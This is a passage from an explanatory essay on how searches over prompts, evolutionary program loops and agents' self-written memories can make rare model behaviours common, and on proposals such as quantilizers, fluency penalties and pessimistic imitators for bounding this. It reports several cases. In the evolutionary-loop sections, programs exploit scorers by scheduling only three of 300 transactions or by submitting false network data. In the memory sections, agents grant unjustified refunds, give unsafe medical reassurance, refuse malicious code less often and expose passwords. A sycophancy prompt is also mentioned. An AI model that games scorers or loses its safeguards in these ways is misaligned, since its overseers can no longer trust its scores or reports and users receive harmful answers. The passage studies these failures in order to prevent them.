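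When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversation but kept the total KL allowance the same, the average KL divergence per token halved. The share of empty responses stayed about the same with an allowance of 10 nats and rose with 20. A developer who tracked only the average per token would wrongly conclude that the longer conversations were closer to normal.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the agent had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's. A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. This is a guess, because they didn't check the training data.

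Someone choosing among complete conversations would have to pick the best of 60,000 to move the distribution by ten nats. An agent that picks the best of four lines at each of 16 turns can move it about as far with only 64 lines in total.

The experiment has other limitations. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the seven training runs because the agent earned much less reward than in the others. The models are weak by current standards, and a silent teacher is a mild failure. The theory also predicts that high-reward policies tend to be simple because they are optimal, but this test couldn't confirm that, since silence is simple for other reasons. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the agent's choices, whereas a context search changes no weights. The finding most relevant to context search is that Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence once the transcript contained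 enough of it.

### Feeding the best outputs back

Some systems run loops of this kind with frozen models to find better computer programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called FunSearch. A person supplies a scoring program and a function to improve. Each prompt shows the model two of the better versions found so far, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of increasing score. The prompt ends with the first line of version 2, and the model writes the rest. FunSearch scores the result, stores it if it runs correctly, and builds later prompts from the stored versions, favouring those with high scores.

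FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found it, and the searches used around a million samples. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think that the model mostly suggested slight improvements to programs it was shown, and that the discovery came from accumulating them. Selection over rounds should help most when the score is graded and progress comes in many small steps.

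FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, needs thousands of samples instead of millions, and gives the model more information in each prompt. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. One was to find the smallest possible Nikodym sets, which are a kind of set of points in a q-by-q grid. Without hints, AlphaEvolve could leave out only about q log q points. When the prompt gave only the number of points that could be left out, about q¹·⁵, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later reached the full amount.

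The same model might have matched these successes with independent samples. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, tested this with GPT-5 Mini. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each method on each task. For comparison, they independently sampled 8,000 programs per task from a prompt that contained only the task description. An evolutionary attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt included earlier programs.

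For the same number of tokens, the evolutionary methods' best scores were at most 5% higher in 12 of the 15 combinations. They were 23% to 28% higher in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, which involves placing points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues explain that on this problem, editing a good program keeps improving the score for a long time. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt did almost as well as editing.

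So real loops often improve scores much less than the nᵏ bound might suggest. But a small difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in probability. On a circle-packing task, the last doubling of independent samples didn't measurably improve the best score, while two of the evolutionary methods scored 4% higher. It might take a huge number of further samples to close that gap. Oved and colleagues add that the evolutionary scores were still rising when the comparison was made, so their figures understate the advantage.

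However, more rounds don't always help. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same group compared longer runs with more runs. On a task about scheduling work for language-model servers, one method did best with 60 rounds per run and gained nothing from continuing to 200. The number of useful selections can be much smaller than the number of rounds.

### How an exploit spreads

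One task was to schedule 300 transactions so that they finish quickly, but the scoring code didn't check that a schedule included all of them. One evolutionary method found a program that scheduled only three transactions. That program scored five times as high as the best independent sample. When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the method's advantage fell to 2%.

The exploit then came to dominate the contexts. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and they made up more than a third of the candidates. None of the 8,000 independent samples had a comparable score, so the exploit's rate under the original prompt was probably below 1 in 2,600. Within that run, the loop made the exploit at least several hundred times more common without changing the model's weights. This shows how far an exploit can spread after it is discovered, but discovery may be rare,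 since only two of the method's 40 runs found the exploit.

Selection favours programs that exploit the scorer, and the next prompt then shows them to the model as examples to build on. Best-of-n also favours exploits, but it doesn't feed them back into the prompt. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that a separate agent read every program that passes the scoring, and that the system keep any that seem to exploit the scorer out of later prompts. This limits the spread only if the separate agent recognises the exploit.

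Some exploits are hard to recognise. In another of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs plan how to send data across a network as cheaply as possible. The scorer calculated the cost from connection data submitted with each plan, so a program could lower its calculated cost by submitting false data. Running the program again gave the same wrong score, and only a comparison with the real network revealed the problem. Georgiev and colleagues report similar loopholes in mathematics. For example, a scorer may check only selected points to confirm that a function is positive, and the search then finds a function that is negative between them.

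A loop can also produce text that is unfamiliar to the scorer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search for prompts that would make a model give unsafe answers, with a second model scoring how unsafe each answer was. The search produced text so strange that the scoring model began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled with prompts that didn't work. These high scores were not evidence that the target model's behaviour had changed. The researchers switched to a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

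People who run these systems therefore spend much of their effort on the scorer. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the need to design an "unhackable" scorer by hand. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activations. They usually did a small trial run, then investigated why results on held-out data lagged behind the scores the search had optimised.

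Newer systems give the model more control over its context. In *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), an agent keeps one conversation throughout the search. Between submissions, it can write and run its own experiments, and the results stay in the conversation. On two tasks and with three different models, it produced better programs than an otherwise identical agent that couldn't run experiments. Both versions had the same number of scored submissions, so the difference came from information the agent had gathered. Peng and colleagues also withheld most of each scoring run's output, because a program could otherwise have leaked facts about the hidden test data through its error messages.

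### Memory that an agent writes for itself

Many agents keep notes between tasks, and the way they store them can act as selection over rounds, even without a separate scorer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save episodes with good feedback and later retrieve the ones most similar to a new task. Actions that got good feedback then shape later contexts, whether or not they were right.

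Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent of this kind for 100 rounds, testing it with ten requests every ten rounds. Its rate of unsafe answers was stable until it rose suddenly at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. With only ten requests per test, the exact timing means little, but the logs show how one rewarded mistake can affect many later decisions.

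Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories of past experiences for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one set, reassuring replies had earned good ratings, and a medical agent given these memories told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8% of the 40 cases on average, and none did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to suggest a bad lesson, so the figure measures how strongly such memories can steer a model, not how often an agent would acquire them.

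Memories from ordinary work can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B do real programming tasks for three rounds and summarise useful strategies. When they put these strategies in its context and asked for malicious code, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Without the memories, best-of-n would need at least 34 draws to raise the harmful share that much. When the researchers told the model to treat the memories only as references, the refusal rate rose to 66.9% and the harmful share fell to 13.1%.

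In another of their results, an optimiser redesigned a coding agent's workflow to improve its scores on harmless tasks, and the refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them or chose among them. If three independent attempts each have a 36.3% chance of refusal, all three will be refusals 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. So the main cause may be selection among three samples that favoured detailed answers over refusals, rather than a change in the system's character. This is consistent with the anchoring argument, since the model already complied with most of the requests before the redesign.

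The effect of memory is hard to isolate because the tasks can also change over time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company, in the period before it collapsed. Violations accumulated both with and without memory, partly because the emails themselves became more sensitive. In their main experiments, they therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and tested each copy on the same requests. They counted a violation only if the agent behaved safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

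With this method, violations usually still increased as the memory grew. In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, memory systems that searched widely through old records had violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%. The requests behind these rates had already caused at least one system to fail in a pilot, so rates in normal use would be lower. Shuffling the order of past interactions changed some results but didn't remove the upward trend, which suggests that the memory's content mattered more than the order in which it built up.

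Summaries also added errors. In one example, the agent had seen two emails about severance pay, one offering £15,000 and the other £25,000. It stored a summary that gave £15,000 to £25,000 as the range for European staff, and later told a third employee to expect £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for the gradual loss of accuracy through repeated summaries. Long-running agents risk this drift whenever they condense their history to save space, as Peng and colleagues' agents do when a conversation grows too long.

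The office assistants failed mostly by repeating the wrong information. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents with access to a computer's files and passwords. In each of 20 tests, the agent had earlier written a workflow note that would expose passwords if followed carelessly. They then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. In all seven combinations of model and software, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, violations became more common as notes were added, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4 committed violations in up to two of the 20 tests on one platform and up to six on the other.

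Since the unsafe note was the same each time, the extra text must have changed how the model responded to it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the harmless notes drew attention away from safety instructions and made work close to passwords seem routine, but they didn't test these explanations separately. Nobody had searched for a harmful context or selected the notes for their effect, so a limit on the number of samples would have made no difference.

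Fixed safety instructions may not be enough to prevent such drift. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that static instructions in the prompt gave insufficient protection to agents whose memories included misleading records, noisy tool results and biased feedback. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead used a monitor to check the retrieved memories before the agent answered. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in the simulated offices but also raised many false alarms. Memory design also mattered. The violation rate of a system that retrieved mainly recent interactions often stayed between 10% and 20%, with little or no rise as its history grew.

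## Can the search over contexts be kept close to ordinary text?

Limiting the search over contexts can restore part of the anchoring guarantee. But the limits that are easy to apply still allow many bad prompts, and the limit with the strongest guarantee had no practical version in 2024.

### Quantilizing over contexts

A developer could choose contexts with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution μ. Here μ could be a distribution over system prompts that people have written for similar products. The developer would rank these contexts by how well their outputs score, pick one at random from the top fraction q, draw n fresh outputs from it and keep the best.

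As Carey proves, a quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so it picks context c with probability at most μ(c)/q. Given c, the best of n outputs falls in an unwanted set S with probability at most n · p(S | c). Multiplying these and adding over all contexts gives

P(final output in S) ≤ (n/q) · (average of p(S | c) over μ).

If q = 0.01, n = 100 and the average rate is 10⁻⁷, the final output is in S with probability at most 10⁻³.

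The developer can draw N contexts from μ and pick at random among the best qN, without listing every possible context. The same bound holds because the top group can't contain more bad contexts than the whole sample does. For example, picking at random from the best 100 of 10,000 contexts makes a bad context at most 100 times as likely as in a single draw from μ, while always taking the single best raises that limit to 10,000 times.

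The guarantee is useful only if the average rate of the behaviour is already very low. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, a tester has to draw about 30 million outputs, each from a fresh context, and never see the behaviour. Even if only one context in 1,000 makes the behaviour almost certain, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may pick such a context 10% of the time. Attempts to get past a model's refusals could easily make up one in 1,000 of the prompts that people have written.

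The method also loses much of what makes prompt search useful. Selecting the top 1% supplies at most 6.6 bits, less than half of what one freely chosen token can carry. The prompt that enabled GPT-4o to write code for an unfamiliar chip contained facts from hardware manuals, and a general collection of prompts would almost never include such a prompt. Experts could write a thousand prompts from the manuals, but they would then be doing most of the work meant for the optimiser.

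The developer also cannot edit the chosen context afterwards. Carey restates Taylor's result that a strategy can do arbitrarily badly in the worst case if it ever takes an action that has zero probability under the trusted distribution, and an edited context may be such an action. Carey adds that the same problem can affect methods that pick the option with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations.

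### Penalising improbable prompts

A fluency penalty is a weighted sum of this kind. The search looks for the prompt c with the highest value of

score(c) + β · log p(c),

where p(c) is the prompt's probability under a language model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If scores run from 0 to 1, the winner's surprisal can exceed that of any rival, such as a prompt written by hand, by at most 1/β nats. With β = 0.02, that is 50 nats, or 72 bits. Random tokens use up this allowance after about five positions. An ordinary sentence uses it slowly, and can still carry the few dozen bits needed to make a rare behaviour common.

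The penalty would give a much stronger guarantee if the search sampled a prompt instead of taking the best one. It could draw each prompt with probability proportional to p(c) · exp(score(c)/β), which has the same form as the optimal distribution under a KL penalty. No prompt's probability could then increase by more than a factor of exp(1/β), and this factor could replace 1/q in the bound for quantilizers. Taking the single best prompt has no such limit, because it can raise the probability of a 30-token sentence from about 10⁻²⁷ to 1.

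Researchers have studied the penalty mainly as a defence against overfitting, which happens when a prompt suits the examples used in the search but fails on new ones. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short descriptions. Their search built a description of each class one token at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens. The descriptions did nearly as well on new images as on those used in the search, although one might expect a search this large to find descriptions that worked only by luck.

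To explain this, they used a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee that becomes weaker as the chosen prompt becomes less probable under a distribution fixed in advance. With a language model supplying that distribution, the bound is

error on new data ≤ error in the search + √[(s + ln(m/δ) + 2) / (2m − 1)].

Here s is the prompt's surprisal in nats, m is the number of examples, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If s = 50 and δ = 0.01, the error on new data can exceed the error measured during the search by at most 6 percentage points with 10,000 examples, or 39 points with 200.

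| Images and prompts | Error in the search | Error on new images | PAC-Bayes bound | Bound if all prompts count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, searched | 2.3% | 2.8% | 6.3% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100, searched | 14.2% | 18.0% | 26.6% | 47.1% |
| ImageNet, written by hand | 24.3% | 25.6% | 31.9% | 44.8% |

These bounds are unusually tight for deep learning, but they assume that CLIP never trained on the images used in the search, which only its developer could check. Akinwande and colleagues also tested the search after randomising some of the labels. Accuracy fell on both the training images and new ones, so the search could not find prompts that fit the random labels.

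They also added a fluency penalty to the search, using LLaMA-7B as the language model. The penalty tightened the bounds with little loss of accuracy but did not make the prompts much more coherent. In another experiment, they considered only tokens with high probability under the language model. The strictest version left 185 of LLaMA's 32,000 tokens and raised the error slightly. With 185 choices per position, six tokens can still carry 45 bits.

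With only 20 images per class, the bound on the CIFAR-10 error rose to 63%, although the actual error was 14%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) tightens the bound for small datasets by using each prompt's probability under the language model given a short description of the task. Its experiments optimised a question for detecting hate speech with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, using at most a few hundred examples. A search for accuracy alone produced a long question about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to cause harm. A search that minimised the bound produced "Is this hate speech?" The short question's bound was 46.8%, while the long one's exceeded 100% and therefore gave no guarantee. The short question also had a lower error on new comments, 11.2% against 14.1%, though the margins of error overlapped.

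The task description strongly affects which prompts count as ordinary. It made one handwritten question, "Does this input contain hate speech?", about 300,000 times more probable. A different description could also make harmful prompts much more probable. Instructions to cheat, for example, would probably count as ordinary text if they followed the paragraph that Biddulph and Carroll added to make their optimiser suggest hacks.

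A prompt that doesn't overfit can still be harmful. Biddulph and Carroll's sycophancy prompt also worked on users in the test set, so a tight bound on its proxy reward would only have confirmed that the deception would keep earning reward.

A developer with a reliable harm detector could apply the bound to harm. Madras and colleagues use a version that is tighter when the search finds no errors. If the search tried a prompt with a surprisal of 50 nats on 10,000 examples and detected no harm, this version puts the harm rate below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. Testing the finished prompt on 10,000 fresh examples, again with no harm detected, would put the harm rate below 0.03%. The second bound is tighter because it doesn't have to account for the other prompts the search might have chosen.

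### Asking people what is plausible

A language model can estimate how likely a text is, but people can also judge whether they believe it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed searching for background text that people find plausible and that helps them explain known data. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, describes a simplified version. Let D be a set of examples, each with an input x and a correct label y. The search looks for the text z with the highest value of

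log H(z) + the sum, over all examples in D, of log H(y | x, z).

H(z) is the probability a person gives to the text z being true, and H(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the label y after seeing the input x, assuming z is true.

In Barnes's example, the task is to identify dog breeds. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but the new photos include huskies on grass. A neural network trained on D may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky". Written out as instructions, that rule fits D just as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". A person finds the second text far more plausible, so the first term of the formula favours it.

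The full procedure has four steps:

1. People compare candidate texts for plausibility and judge how likely various labels are given a text. Two models learn to imitate these judgements.
2. A search uses the two models to find the best text, z*. People keep judging the candidates it reaches, so that the imitations stay accurate.
3. People use z* to label a random sample of the new photos.
4. A third model learns to imitate these labels and then labels the remaining new photos.

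People decide how to apply what was learned from the old photos to the new ones, and the final model only handles photos like those it was trained on. The text z is a searched context, and the fluency penalty uses human belief instead of the language model's probability. Human belief is also a more direct test of plausibility than low surprisal.

However, the plausibility term stays the same size, while the term for how well a text predicts the labels grows with the number of examples. If people find one text a million times less plausible than another, it starts 13.8 nats behind. Over 10,000 examples, it can make up that difference by making each label 0.14% more probable on average. This is desirable when the labels are right, since strong evidence should overcome a first impression. But when the labels reward cheating, the same effect favours a text that describes the cheating. People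 may find such a text plausible. In the sycophancy experiment, it would have been true to say that the grader rewards agreement with trusting users. Human plausibility judgments are therefore better at ruling out false explanations of the data than at correcting for labels that reward the wrong behaviour.

Long texts are also hard for people to judge. Barnes suggests that AI systems could help, for example by debating what the text implies while people listen. But *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that people would still have to judge the whole text by looking at small pieces of it. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements, and a reader believes each one with 99% confidence. If the statements are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.00004. If they are either all true or all false, it is 0.99. The reader can't tell which figure is closer from their confidence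 in each statement alone.

Checking pairs of statements doesn't solve this either, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. Suppose the statements are "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4". Any two of them are both true only if the roll is 1, which has probability ¼, and the same holds for all three. If the last statement is instead "the roll is 2 or 3", each pair still has probability ¼, but the three can't all be true. A reader who checks a long context two statements at a time could therefore approve a contradictory combination.

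It may not be possible to sort the statements into separate topics and judge each topic on its own. Irving, Shah and Hubinger, whose discussion *Notes on Learning the Prior* examines, point out that a generative model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, so there is no natural place to divide the topics.

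Some knowledge may also be hard to put into words. Barnes gives the example of a blind person who has to classify photos by following written instructions for every pixel. An alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as dog ears or fluffy coats. But a note could wrongly describe the snow detector as a husky detector. The labels on the training photos would fit just as well, so people would have to notice the mistake by examining the network's structure.

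Christiano later said that z will probably have to look much more like a network's weights than a library of text. In an interview quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said that the direction seemed right, but that they had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. A simpler option is already available for short prompts, where people can read the optimised prompt and delete any instructions to cheat.

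### Taking the lowest credible probability

Cohen and colleagues leave the context unrestricted and change the reference distribution. They propose replacing the imitator, which an optimiser can exploit, with a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022.

The pessimistic imitator considers many models of how the trusted people behave, weights each one according to the evidence so far, and ranks them by weight. A model is credible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any credible model assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

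The table shows a made-up case with three credible models.

| Next action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Have a colleague check it | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Delete the original data | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ask for help | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.10 |

An ordinary imitator that averaged the three models would give deletion a probability of 0.7%, and best-of-100 selection could raise that to about 49%. The pessimistic imitator uses the minimum instead, so the probability stays at zero because one credible model gives deletion zero probability. Using the minimum also protects against the twins in the earlier theorem, which are hypotheses that match the trusted people until something new happens and then favour high-reward actions. Adding a twin can't raise the minimum probability of an action,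 though it can raise the average.

Let ν be the pessimistic imitator, τ the true behaviour of the trusted people and π any policy for the agent. Theorem 4 states that, for any limit b,

if KL(π ‖ ν) ≤ b, then KL(π ‖ τ) ≤ b.

If τ is one of the credible models, ν never gives an action a higher probability than τ does. Dividing π's probabilities by ν's therefore gives ratios at least as large as dividing them by τ's, so the average of their logarithms, the KL divergence, is at least as large too. This means an agent that stays close to the imitator must also be close to the people themselves, which is not guaranteed with an ordinary imitator.

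The theorem requires τ to remain credible. This holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times τ's initial weight. If that weight is one in a million and the developer accepts a 1% risk of failure, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. A threshold that low admits many models. The more they disagree, the lower the minimum probabilities become, and the more often the agent has to ask for help.

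The guarantee is relevant to context search because it compares the agent with trusted people who have seen the same history. If someone finds a context c and draws n outputs from the pessimistic imitator, the chance that the selected output is in S is at most n · τ(S | c). So a context can make a behaviour common only if it would also make trusted people fairly likely to behave that way. A string of gibberish that gets an ordinary model to comply with a dangerous request would puzzle a person, who would presumably still refuse.

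Requests for help become rarer over time, but under the guarantee the decline can be slow. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the sum of the cubed help probabilities over all time is finite. That would permit a probability of 1/t⁰·⁴ at step t, for example. After a million steps, the agent would be asking for help only 0.4% of the time, but it would have asked about 6,600 times in total.

Cohen and colleagues proposed using the pessimistic imitator as a reference distribution in 2024, when it was still an open question how to approximate it in practice. The exact method requires weights for a vast range of possible models, including every computable one in the version based on Solomonoff induction. A language model such as Mixtral provides only a single distribution, trained to predict well on average, and does not show which other models are still credible.

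Cohen and colleagues suggest that training several models and taking the minimum might help. They are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important possibility. Networks trained on similar data may all make the same mistake, and taking the minimum would not correct it. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

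### Which bad contexts each proposal would stop

| Proposal | Unreadable strings | Readable instructions to cheat | Contexts an agent builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizing over contexts | Stops nearly all, if they are very rare in the trusted set | Limits them, if they are very rare in the trusted set | No guarantee for text that comes from outside |
| Fluency penalty | Stops many | Stops few | Stops few |
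| Human plausibility | Stops most | Stops some, if the text is short and the reader knows the task | Depends on people keeping up with the text |
| Pessimistic imitator | Allows the string, but limits its effect | Allows the instructions, but limits their effect | Limits their effect in theory |

Agents are the hardest case for any method that chooses contexts. A quantilizer can't choose which emails arrive or what a web page contains. It could choose among the notes an agent writes, but the factors multiply over the steps. With q = 0.01 and n = 100, two steps allow a factor of 10⁸, so an average rate of 10⁻⁷ no longer gives a useful guarantee.

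Al-Tawaha and colleagues' agents became more likely to expose passwords as unrelated notes accumulated. Judging each piece of text separately would not have prevented this either, because the notes were fluent and harmless, so a fluency penalty or a careful reader would have been unlikely to reject them.

The pessimistic imitator is the only one of these proposals whose guarantee covers the whole history, whatever the source of its text. It is likely to ask for help most often when the history is unfamiliar, because credible models disagree there. That is the right time to ask, but the person must then understand a situation that the agent may have taken thousands of steps to reach. The guarantee is also no better than the trusted people's judgement. If a forged email would persuade them to send a payment, the agent may also send the payment without asking anyone.
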